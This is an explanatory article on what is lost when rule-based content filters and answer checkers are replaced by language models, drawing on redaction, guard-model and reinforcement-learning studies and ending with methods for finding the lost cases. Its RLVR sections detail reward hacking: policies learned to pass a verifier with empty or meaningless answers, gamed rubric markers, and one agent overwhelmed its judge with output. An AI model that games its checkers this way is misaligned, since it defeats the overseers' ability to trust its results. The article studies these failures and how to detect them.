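Palacios and colleagues discovered by accident that many of their language models' apparent false positives were correct. The models had redacted 414 details that the annotators had not marked, and each counted as an error. An expert examined 49 of these, which involved 22 terms such as building names and operating-room codes, and judged all 49 to be genuine identifiers. The researchers then marked those 22 terms wherever they occurred in the 10 notes with the most disagreement, which added 227 details to the annotations.

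On those 10 notes, Sonnet 4.6 with the basic prompt had a recall of 0.972 against the original labels and 0.847 against the corrected ones. Adding the local identifiers to the prompt raised the second figure to 0.980. The researchers picked these notes because of the disagreement, so the size of this difference is not typical. Still, the basic prompt had the best combined score on the original labels for all 100 notes, so a team relying on that score would have chosen the prompt that leaked more.

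### One threshold for common and rare cases

Teams commonly set a classifier's threshold wherever it gives the best overall score on a test set. A popular score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The following invented figures are for a test set with 950 harmful cases of a common type and 50 of a rare type.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
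| Common cases caught | 900 | 880 |
| Rare cases caught | 40 | 5 |
| False alarms | 400 | 100 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The higher threshold performs much better overall, but it misses nearly all the rare cases. Rare cases are more likely to be missed than common ones because a model tends to give middling scores to things it has seen few examples of. A rule with a fixed pattern has no such trade-off, because it catches every case that matches the pattern, however rare.

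In the notes from Texas Children's Hospital, dates made up 72% of the marked details, while the two categories with the most local identifiers made up 3.7%. Tuning a filter to the overall score on these notes therefore mostly tunes it to dates. A language model that answers yes or no may have no numerical threshold, but an instruction such as "redact when in doubt" has a similar effect and usually applies to all categories at once.

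Coverage at a single setting can be very uneven. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Poly-Guard*, tested 19 guard models, which are filters that judge whether text going into or out of a language model is unsafe. The benchmark has more than 100,000 examples, which language models wrote from the rules in over 150 policy documents. Its main results are by domain, such as finance or law, so they do not give recall for each type of harm. These are some of the recall figures, in percent:

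| | Messaging | GDPR | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 36.3 | 60.2 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 36.0 | 86.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 49.4 | 24.5 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 7.5 | 69.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8 | 3.4 | 60.6 | 65.8 | 29.0 | 75.9 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 81.6 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 74.3 | 54.6 | 90.0 |

Across Meta's three successive Llama Guard models, recall on private messaging improved with each version, while recall on violations of the GDPR, the European data protection law, fell from 60% to 25% and then to 3%. A company that upgraded from the first version to the third for its messaging service would have lost nearly all its coverage of GDPR violations, even though it was replacing one learned filter with another.

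Some of the lost coverage came from flagging too broadly, as an overbroad rule does. Llama Guard 2's F1 scores for finance and law imply a precision of about 50% on a benchmark that pairs harmful examples with harmless ones, so it must have flagged harmless examples in those areas almost as often as harmful ones.

Kang and colleagues used each model's verdicts without varying the thresholds, so their figures can't show whether a poor result comes from a badly placed threshold or from a model that never learned about the domain. They also did not test any rule-based filter for comparison.

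### A model's verdict depends on the surrounding text

A regular expression gives the same result on the same string every time. If it is written to match social security numbers in the standard format, it will usually match one whether the rest of the message is a formal letter or a joke. A language model processes the whole message, so its result can change with the wording, length, language or other content.

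In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) compared Presidio with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model given only a prompt. They created test messages by writing templates and filling them with invented personal details. One set had 350 details in 100 tidy messages. The other had 2,330 details in 560 messy messages, which had typos, slang, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages. The table shows recall in percent.

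| | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.2 |
| IP addresses | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86.3 |
| Payment card numbers | 90.0 | 70.0 | 100 | 54.3 |
| Email addresses | 100 | 95.2 | 100 | 93.8 |
| Phone numbers | 80.0 | 76.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Dates of birth | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.9 |
| Names of people | 96.7 | 95.1 | 73.3 | 77.7 |
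| Locations | 72.5 | 45.7 | 93.8 | 47.1 |

On the tidy messages, the model matched or beat Presidio on everything except names. On the messy messages, it missed 8% of the social security numbers and 14% of the IP addresses, while Presidio's patterns still found all of them. A team that tested only on tidy messages would miss this gap and conclude that it could safely drop the patterns for numbers.

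These figures somewhat overstate how much would leak, because a detail counts as found only if the model also gives it the right type. Qwen labelled many payment card numbers as social security numbers, but a redaction tool would still have removed them. But some failures were complete. For 14 of the 560 messages, Qwen produced output that a program could not read. For at least one chatty message, Qwen returned an empty list even though the message contained an email address that any email pattern would have matched.

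Rules still depend on the exact form of an identifier, so Presidio missed email addresses with "at" and "dot" spelled out, and phone numbers with an extension. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for anonymisation tools, found that tools based on language models often kept near-perfect recall when identifiers were spelled out, while tagger-based ones often failed. Zafar and Nowaczyk also point out that a larger model, or one trained for the task, might handle messy text better than Qwen did.

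A language model can give different answers to the same input. Palacios and colleagues ran their best configurations five times, with the temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it. The F1 score of Sonnet 4.6 alone stayed between 0.905 and 0.910. A pipeline in which Sonnet redacted the notes and Claude Opus 4.8 restored text that had been redacted unnecessarily varied much more, from 116 to 327 false alarms. Opus 4.8 does not accept a temperature setting, which may explain part of the variation. Small rounding differences between runs can also change one token, which can change everything the model writes after it.

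GPT-oss-20B, another model in the same test, had trouble with length and cut off some of its answers, so its recall fell below that of TiDE, an older Stanford tool that combines patterns with a tagger.

### Where the model covers what the rule did

Replacing rules with a learned filter sometimes loses almost no coverage. In tests by Posada and colleagues, the regular expressions in Stanford's new software alone found 56% of the identity numbers in Stanford's notes. The tagger alone found 90%, and adding the regular expressions raised that to 91%. Across all nine categories, the regular expressions made no measurable difference to recall on those notes, and they slightly harmed the results for locations.

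*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports an even clearer result for a different task. A set of 48 regular expressions correctly classified 84% of documents with leaked credentials and none of the medical documents, while a fine-tuned language model correctly classified 96% of the credential documents and 68% of the medical ones. The language model's developer made the comparison, but bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap on medical documents.

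The results from Texas Children's Hospital were more mixed. TiDE found every medical record number but only 48% of phone numbers and 16% of miscellaneous identifiers. The four best language models did better on average, by 49 percentage points on phone numbers and 48 on miscellaneous identifiers. They still missed many local identifiers, as did the other systems.

All these studies measure recall on categories chosen in advance. They can show that a model catches what a rule was meant to catch, and sometimes that one rule was catching what another missed. But if Stanford's patterns also removed something sensitive outside the nine categories, the comparison would have counted that removal as a false alarm.

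### Writing the old rule into the instructions

Copying the old rule into the new model's prompt either brings back the false alarms or leaves the gap in coverage. If the model applies a digit rule literally, it will flag order numbers again. If it applies the rule according to its purpose, it will still let bank account numbers through.

It is also uncertain how much a model's verdict depends on the rule in its prompt. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, gave five openly available models a description of a situation and a rule, such as a provision of the GDPR or a website's policy, and asked whether the situation complied. They then kept the situation and changed the rule in three ways. They deleted it, swapped it for a rule from another field, or reversed its obligations by turning "must" into "must not". Their measure is the share of verdicts that changed:

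$$\mathrm{OCS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[V(d_i,R_i)\neq V(d_i,R_i')\bigr]$$

Here $V$ is the model's verdict, $d_i$ the situation, $R_i$ the original rule and $R_i'$ the altered one. The abbreviation stands for "output compliance sensitivity". A value of 0 means changing the rule never changed the verdict. The test used about 200 situations from each of 20 fields. All figures in the table are percentages.

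| | Accuracy with rule | Accuracy without rule | Changed when deleted | Changed when swapped | Changed when reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3 | 90.7 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9 | 91.4 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.9 | 87.5 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 90.3 | 91.6 | 7.6 | 10.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 50.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The four general-purpose models were almost as accurate without the rule as with it. This doesn't show that they ignore rules, because the description of a situation is often enough to infer the answer. The researchers therefore looked at the cases that a model got right only when it had the rule. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 such cases, and swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of the verdicts in them.

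That result is more relevant to a team replacing a filter. A model checking for payment cards would treat a bank account number as harmless, so the verdict has to come from the text of the old rule. The result is encouraging but weak, because the researchers selected cases where deleting the rule had already changed the verdict. The rate was clearly higher than chance only for Llama 3.1 8B.

Llama Guard 3 did badly for a different reason. Meta built it around 14 fixed categories of unsafe content, and the researchers replaced these with a single category containing the rule. The model then judged nearly every situation compliant, and its accuracy was close to chance. Sadhu and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar task, so the result is weak evidence of how the model performs on its own categories. It suggests that a team can't simply add one of its old in-house rules to a guard model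 and expect the model to apply it.

Another prompt made each model quote the relevant part of the rule before answering. On the cases where the verdict had never changed, no model improved significantly, and Qwen's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points.

An important limitation of the study is that its standard prompt cut off every rule after 300 characters, so some models may never have received the decisive clause. The results also depend on the task. On contract questions, where the rule was a statement to check against an excerpt, Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict 32% of the time, compared with 8% in the main test. None of the five models tested is among the strongest of 2026, which may follow a supplied rule more closely.

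Specific instructions can help, as the hospital abbreviations did with Sonnet 4.6. But when Palacios and colleagues gave the same additions to MiniMax M2.5, its overall recall fell by 14 percentage points. A team that moves a rule into a prompt should therefore test the rule on the model it will use. Deleting the rule and counting how many verdicts change is an easy first check because it requires no labels.

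## What happened when answer checkers were replaced in reinforcement learning

The closest controlled evidence on replacing rules with models comes from training language models to solve math problems. The rules there check answers instead of blocking harmful text, but researchers can do something that is hard to do on a live product. They can train the same model several times, using a rule to check answers in one run and a learned checker in another, and compare the results. In the main experiment of this kind, using a learned checker helped in some runs. In others, the checker accepted meaningless answers, and the model being trained learned to produce them.

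### What a rule-based verifier rejects

The training method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model in training, or *policy*, writes several answers to each problem, and a verifier compares the final result of each with a reference answer. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. A common algorithm, GRPO, turns these rewards into a score for each answer, its *advantage*:

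$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation cover all answers to the same problem. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

A rule-based verifier uses hand-written code to compare an answer with the reference answer. The simplest ones compare strings, while better ones parse mathematical notation, so they can accept 1/2 when the reference is 0.5. A model-based verifier uses a language model to make the comparison.

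A rule-based verifier rejects every answer it can't match to the correct one, whereas a keyword list blocks only what its author described. Empty answers and strings of nonsense therefore earn no reward from the verifier, although nobody wrote a rule against them. This coverage was incidental in that the people who wrote the rule were thinking of wrong solutions to mathematical problems, even though its purpose is to reject everything except the right answer. The people who later tested the replacements were also thinking of wrong solutions.

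### The case against the rule

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, first measured how often three widely used rule-based verifiers were right. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets and collected 8,000 answers from several language models. GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the reference. Two people checked a sample of 1,000 such labels, including some for science questions, and almost always agreed with GPT-4o.

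In these tests, a "positive" is a correct answer, not a harmful text. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so a verifier with high precision accepts few wrong answers. Recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts.

All three verifiers had a precision of about 99% or more on answers from the strongest model in the test, but their recall was lower. The simplest one, which mostly compares strings, accepted 86% of the correct answers on average, and the other two accepted 92% to 93%. For example, a rule rejected the correct answer 45° when the reference was π/4. On a set of general science questions, recall was only 35% to 58%.

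The rules' recall was also lower on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that these models solve harder problems, whose answers the rules misjudge more often. The rules would therefore make more errors as training succeeded, and each error would teach the policy to avoid a correct answer, which is a good reason to want a better verifier.

### The hybrid and its results

Huang and colleagues kept the rule in their *hybrid verifier*. The rule checks each answer first, and any answer it accepts earns the reward. A small language model then reviews only the answers the rule rejected, and can overturn the rejection. This design seems cautious, since it keeps a rule with near-perfect precision and uses the model only where the rule is weak.

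The first reviewer was an untuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. On DeepScaleR, the main training set, adding it to the rule raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8% and lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%. The researchers then fine-tuned the same model on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. On average, the untuned model recognised 49% of the correct answers that the rule had rejected, and the fine-tuned model recognised 62%. Fine-tuning also raised precision on the rejected answers from 68% to 73%.

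Next they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, with each verifier and with *general-verifier*, a model another team had fine-tuned to check answers. The table gives the average score on six mathematical benchmarks, except in the last row, which gives the score on one science benchmark. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint (saved version) of a run.

| Training data | Before training | Rule only | Hybrid, untuned model | Hybrid, general-verifier | Hybrid, fine-tuned model |
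|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0 | 58.7 | – | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | – | 45.0 | 35.9 |

With the untuned model or general-verifier, the hybrid beat the rule every time, by 1.9 to 3.6 points. The untuned model added about a quarter to the training time, but the rule did not catch up even with more computing time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that other researchers gained 2.6 to 2.8 points with TinyV, a small model that also reviews only a rule's rejections.

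The fine-tuned verifier had beaten its untuned version in the static tests, but it did worse in training. On DeepScaleR, the training reward suddenly rose after about 450 iterations. To check whether the answers had really improved, Huang and colleagues computed an *oracle reward* by having GPT-4o judge the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. The two rewards had stayed close until the sudden rise, but then the oracle reward fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to produce answers that the verifier wrongly accepted, some with almost no content and others long but meaningless, a behavior known as *reward hacking*.

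The score of 55.6 understates the damage because it comes from the run's best checkpoint, not its last. The rewards also diverged on the other two training sets, after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on the science questions. On the science questions, even the best checkpoint was no better than the model before training.

Fine-tuning alone can't explain the failure, since general-verifier was also fine-tuned and its runs didn't fail. The untuned model's prompt told it to reject nonsensical answers, but the fine-tuned model's prompt did not, so the comparison changed two things at once. The missing instruction may have mattered, but probably not on its own, because Huang and colleagues also gave general-verifier the new style of prompt. Still, the instruction explicitly required some of what the rule had covered incidentally, and the next version of the prompt dropped it.

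### Why keeping the rule did not keep its protection

When the policy began to earn rewards for nonsense, the rule was still checking every answer and rejecting the nonsense, but a rejection no longer prevented a reward.

Let $R$ be the answers that the rule rejects, $M$ the answers that the model would reject, and $H$ the wrong answers. The hybrid rejects an answer only if both do, so it rejects $R\cap M$. Compared with the rule alone, it lets through

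$$(R\cap H)\setminus(R\cap M)=(R\cap H)\setminus M$$

The team would have lost the same coverage if it had deleted the rule and used the model alone. Keeping the rule ensured that correct answers it accepted were still rewarded, even if the model would have wrongly rejected them. But the incidental coverage came entirely from the rule's rejections, and the model could overturn any of them.

Requiring both filters to accept an answer would have kept the protection, but also every wrongful rejection, which was the problem the researchers had set out to solve. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a structure much like the hybrid, in which a small language model reviews "appeals" against a rule's rejections. In any design where a model can overturn the rule's rejections, protection against nonsense depends on that model.

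Huang and colleagues then tested how easily they could fool each verifier. They devised 13 patterns of bad answer, from near-empty ones to text that simply claims to be correct, and tried them on 471 problems. The table compares the results with the earlier static tests on answers the rule had rejected. All figures are percentages.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Bad answers accepted | Did the policy exploit it? |
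|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 68 | 49 | 12.3 | No |
| Fine-tuned model | 73 | 62 | 18.8 | Yes |
| general-verifier | 90 | 86 | 7.7 | No |
| xVerify-3B | 90 | 78 | 0.4 | No |

Fine-tuning had made the first model more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to fool with strange ones. Larger models were usually harder to fool, but two models of the same size could differ widely. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the bad answers, while a version specialised in mathematics accepted 12.0%.

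xVerify-3B was by far the sturdiest of the four. It is a *discriminative* verifier, which gives its verdict straight away, whereas the other three are *generative* and write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that a bad answer can steer this reasoning, and that training on plain yes-or-no verdicts teaches a model to ignore irrelevant features of the text. Both are plausible, but xVerify also had different training data, so the experiment can't separate the causes. In a training run with xVerify in the hybrid, the training reward never exceeded the oracle reward by more than 0.004, and the policy's score on a hard competition benchmark, AIME 2024, was still rising at the end. That is only one run. Gupta and Joshi also report that in another study, xVerify improved on a rule by just 0.8 points as a source of rewards, although it was far more accurate in static tests.

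The probe results did not always predict exploitation. The untuned model accepted 24% of near-empty answers and 21% of gibberish, yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to find these weaknesses. But the same policy found similar ones in the fine-tuned model, which accepted 30% of near-empty answers and 11% of gibberish, so luck or the difference in prompts could be the reason instead. Whatever the reason, a training run without exploitation is weak evidence that a verifier has no such weaknesses.

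### How training finds a gap that tests miss

Static tests use answers that models normally give, and hardly any of these are meaningless. Suppose the policy produces a certain kind of nonsense once in 100,000 answers, and the verifier always accepts it. A test on 8,000 answers then has about an 8% chance of containing at least one example. In training, Huang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems per iteration, which comes to about 3.7 million answers in 450 iterations. On average, 37 of them would be this kind of nonsense.

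Training also reacts to what it finds. If seven of eight answers to a hard problem fail and the nonsense passes, the nonsense gets an advantage of about 2.6. On an easy problem where seven of eight answers pass, each of the seven gets only about 0.4. The accepted nonsense thus earns the strongest push exactly where honest attempts fail, and the policy will produce it more often next time. If each update raised its odds by 5%, an answer that began at one in 100,000 would make up half of all answers after about 236 updates. (The starting rate and the 5% are invented, and real growth would be slow at first, when the answer rarely comes up, and then much faster.)

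An error that the policy can't bring about deliberately does much less harm. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct ones that it rejects. As Gupta and Joshi explain, if these errors are random, they shrink the average learning signal by the factor

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

When both error rates are 10%, $J$ is 0.8, so the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the final score on a mathematics benchmark fell only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, the verifier accepted any answer containing a particular word, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Some models tolerate random errors better than others, and random errors can also lower the final score if training time is limited. But Gupta and Joshi conclude from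 the 58 studies that the damage depends more on whether the policy can find and repeat an error than on how common the error is at the start.

Meaningless answers are especially dangerous because a checker may accept the same one on every problem. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this effect by training a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplications. Their verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong answer for each problem. The wrong answer was either specific to each problem or shared by all 64, and the verifier's error rate was the same in both conditions.

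At first, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. After training, this share was 2.5% when the checker accepted different wrong answers for different problems, and 16% when it accepted the same wrong answer across problems. The results differed because the model uses the same parameters for all problems. Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on every problem, and rejecting it on one makes the model less likely to do so. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the difference disappeared.

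The 16% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, so a shared error did not always grow at this setting. At a higher learning rate, the error grew in all ten runs. Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a verifier with both kinds of error. One removed the shared wrong answer, and the other removed an equal number of scattered ones. Removing the shared answer left the model more accurate than the other repair did, by 8 percentage points at the first learning rate and 38 at the higher one. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 after either repair, so it would not have shown which repair was better.

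This may explain why a small loss of precision did so much damage in the hybrid. When a rule accepts a wrong answer, the cause is often a quirk in one problem's notation, and the policy can't reuse that answer elsewhere. A language model that accepts a certain kind of nonsense can do so on almost any problem. This explanation extrapolates from a model with about 100,000 parameters, and Li and colleagues did not test it on a real language model.

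### Why the training log looks normal

The reward can rise, as it does in a successful run, even when the share of answers that are both accepted and correct falls. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of answers that are both accepted and correct is $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 60% to 70% while $q$ rises from 5% to 25%, that share falls from 57% to 52.5%, but the reward still rises because it reflects only $p$.

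Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that training logs alone, however detailed, cannot reveal whether a verifier is accepting wrong answers. Their proof assumes a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in a world where every accepted answer is correct and in a world where some are wrong, training will proceed identically in both and leave identical records. An automatic monitor that uses only those records will therefore raise the alarm equally often in both worlds.

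An engineer who read a page of gibberish in the log would know at once that something was wrong, because they know what a correct answer looks like. The verdicts don't contain that information. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the oracle reward supplied this kind of outside information. Moya and colleagues propose checking some accepted answers for correctness during training and using the results to steer the policy away from wrong answers that get accepted. In their test on a language model, this reversed a decline in correctness.

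### Rubrics in place of reference answers

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no single right answer, so developers often have a language model mark answers against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria like "mentions the main side effects". In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions using either a weak marker, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three of the leading language models of early 2026 served as a reference panel but did not influence the training.

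At regular intervals, the researchers measured the weighted share of criteria newly satisfied according to the marker that all three panel members rejected. With the weak marker, this share grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong marker, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak marker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong marker kept improving.

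The markers often accepted answers that met only part of a criterion or were merely on the right topic. These errors were less obvious than accepting gibberish, and they grew steadily more common during training. The weak marker made the same kinds of error as the strong one, but about seven times as often.

The rubric left things out, so a better marker did not solve the whole problem. Even when the model was trained with the strong marker, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the version from before this training. The answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The model in the card-number example had the same limitation.

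### Rules with gaps and models without them

Keeping a rule isn't always safer than replacing it with a model. Gupta and Joshi find that rules that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, while language models mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On one benchmark, a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. But they also describe a hand-written checker that accepted numbers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. Another hand-written checker was meant to test whether a model could infer a general rule from examples, but it checked only the examples' labels. Models in training learned to list the labels instead of inferring the rule, on up to 74% of the hard tasks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found that realistic bugs in hand-written verifiers for mathematics,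 code and structured output also let whole groups of wrong answers through.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) describe a case where a simplified formula failed as a verifier and a language model did not. They trained models to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request, a task where a program can work out exactly which features of the request mattered. The simplified verifier rewarded an explanation if the features it cited were enough to determine the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones, so the models learned to cite nearly everything. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The true score rose to an average of 0.871 with an exact verifier, and to 0.865 with a language model as judge.

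The researchers also tested the verifiers on prepared explanations, measuring how often each preferred the worse of two and whether it tended to score too high or too low. Before training, the simplified formula preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time and tended to score too high. The language model, which they tested this way only after the original training runs, preferred the worse explanation 9% of the time and tended to score slightly too low. Among verifiers with the same rate of ranking errors, those that scored too high did more damage. The language-model result comes from a single run. The formula also did harm in all ten repetitions on other set-ups, clearly in seven, but much less than in the original runs. The researchers could not explain the difference.

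The failure that Huang and colleagues saw has also occurred elsewhere. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten training runs against a language-model judge collapsed, mostly because the policy had learned to give empty answers. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent in training learned to fill its output with material that overwhelmed the language model checking it. The developers solved this by adding a style check to every task, which in effect restored some broad coverage that did not depend on the right answer.

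Training the judge on known tricks also helps. In the study with the empty answers, it prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused across two datasets. But when the researchers searched for new tricks, they found some that worked on the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

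## Why overall scores hide the loss, and how to find it

Unlike researchers, who can train one model against two verifiers and compare the results, a team that replaces a filter in a live product usually has only a test set and a few scores. In the card-number example, those scores looked excellent even though 145 messages a week with other sensitive numbers began to get through. Scores can miss a loss like this because of how the team labels its test messages, how it averages the results, or how few messages it tests. The team can search for the lost cases directly among the messages that the old rule flags and the new model doesn't.

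### Labels

If the only labels are "card" and "not card", the 145 lost messages count as removed false alarms, and the F1 score for cards rises from 0.53 to 0.92. A larger test set would not reveal the loss, because every additional bank account number would also be labelled "not card". OpenAI's release tests in 2025 had a similar gap, since they included no evaluation for sycophancy.

Suppose the company relabels its test messages as "sensitive" and "not sensitive". Recall now falls slightly, as it should. But F1 still rises, from 0.59 to 0.84, because the model also removes 1,005 genuine false alarms. Accuracy, the share of all messages the filter handles correctly, rises from 99.87% to 99.97%. A company that chooses its filter by either figure would still switch without noticing the loss.

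### Averages

Recall over all sensitive messages falls by less than four points because the 120 newly caught card numbers offset most of the 165 losses. When the two groups are measured separately, recall rises by ten points for card numbers and falls from 75% to 2.5% for all other sensitive messages.

Overall recall also depends on how common each type is. If twice as many messages contained card numbers and the detection rates stayed the same, overall recall would rise from 79.5% to 82.0%, even though the company would still lose the same 145 messages.

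Real filters can be just as uneven. In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) tested a safety filter for AI agents on 300 scenarios in which an agent harms the company that runs it. Without its final layer, the filter caught 75% of them. It caught every leaked credential, but only 57% of cases where an agent smuggled data out through its permitted tools and 43% of cases where an attacker took control of the agent. Recall for each of the eight types of harm differed from the overall figure by more than five points. Zhang built the benchmark after tuning the filter and labelled every scenario himself, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the differences between types are large.

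### Rare cases

Even with good labels and separate figures, a random sample may contain none of the lost messages. In the example they make up a share $p = 145/1{,}000{,}000$ of the traffic. A random sample of $n$ messages contains $np$ of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For 5,000 messages the average is 0.7, and the chance of finding none is 48%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the company would need

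$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx 20{,}700$$

One example would show only that the problem exists. Estimating its size to within about 20% takes roughly 100 examples, and finding that many requires a random sample of about 690,000 messages.

A sample of 5,000 is sensible for other purposes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, used 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations to measure how many more requests the filters would refuse. They refused an extra 0.38%, or about 19 conversations, which is enough for a rough estimate. The lost messages in the card example are 26 times rarer than those extra refusals.

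### Running both filters on the same traffic

*Shadow running* makes a team much more likely to find the lost coverage. The old filter still controls what gets through, while the new one runs on the same traffic and only logs its verdicts. The team can then pick out the *disagreement set*, the messages on which the two filters' verdicts differ.

All of the collateral loss is among the messages that only the rule flags. In the example, there are 1,170 of these in a million, so the company can ignore the other 998,830 when it looks for losses.

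This also means that the company can find the losses by running the model only on the 2,000 messages that the rule flags each week. Running it on all traffic takes far more computation but also shows what the model catches that the rule missed, and how many new false alarms it raises.

The new filter must receive each message before the old one discards it. Many products log only the messages that get through, so a shadow run that reads such a log can't find messages the old filter blocked and the new one would miss. The team should also log failures separately from verdicts. The AWS guide *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* warns that a shadow policy can be incompletely evaluated for some requests. If the program treats a missing verdict as "not flagged", a timeout on a message the old filter blocked will look like a disagreement between the filters.

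A language model's answers can also change when it is run again on the same questions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on 25,282 benchmark questions with identical settings, and 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Moving the same model to different serving software or hardware changed up to 2.8%. A filter that answers only yes or no may be more consistent. A team can check by running the filter twice on the same messages, which also reveals harmful messages it catches only some of the time.

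### Reviewing the disagreements

A team can then estimate the loss as follows:

1. Draw one random sample from the messages that only the old filter flags and another from those that only the new one flags.
2. Hide the verdicts and mix the samples, so that reviewers can't tell which filter flagged a message.
3. Ask reviewers "Is this harmful under any policy?" instead of "Is this the rule's target?", and have them record the type of harm.
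4. For each sample, multiply the share of each type by the size of the group it came from.

The wording of the question in step 3 makes the biggest difference. Of the 1,170 messages that only the rule flags, 20 contain card numbers and 145 contain other sensitive numbers. Reviewers who look at 100 of them and ask only about cards will find about two cards and 98 apparent false alarms. If they ask about any sensitive number, they will also find about 12 of the other kinds, and the chance of finding none of those is about one in a million. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they need to look at 23 messages instead of 20,700.

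If 12 of the 100 contain other sensitive numbers, the company would lose an estimated 140 such messages a week, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80 to 230. Reviewing 400 messages would narrow the interval to roughly 110 to 180. At a minute each, reviewing all 1,170 would take less than 20 hours, so a company this size might as well do it once.

Reviewers who know only one policy will find it hard to judge whether a message breaks any of the others, so they need a list of the company's rules on privacy, fraud, security and so on, plus a category for messages that seem harmful but don't fit any of them. Some cases, like the building names and room codes in the Texas hospital notes, need an expert. A language model could do a first pass, but if it is similar to the new filter, it may well miss the same messages.

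### McNemar's test

Once reviewers have labelled the disagreements, the team can ask whether the difference between the two filters might be chance. The standard method is *McNemar's test*, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the harmful cases on which the filters disagree. Let $b$ be the number that only the old filter catches and $c$ the number that only the new one catches. The test statistic is

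$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the two filters were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin flip, as likely to favour one as the other. The statistic would then exceed 3.841 only about 5% of the time. *BACH* (2018), the report on a competition to classify images of breast tissue, used this threshold to compare the entries with each other and with medical experts. (It also subtracted 1 from the difference before squaring, a common correction that makes the test slightly more cautious.)

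These are the results for a full week of the card example:

| Messages containing | Both catch | Only the rule | Only the model | Neither | $\chi^2$ | Better filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card numbers | 780 | 20 | 120 | 80 | 71.4 | Model |
| Other sensitive numbers | 5 | 145 | 0 | 50 | 145.0 | Rule |
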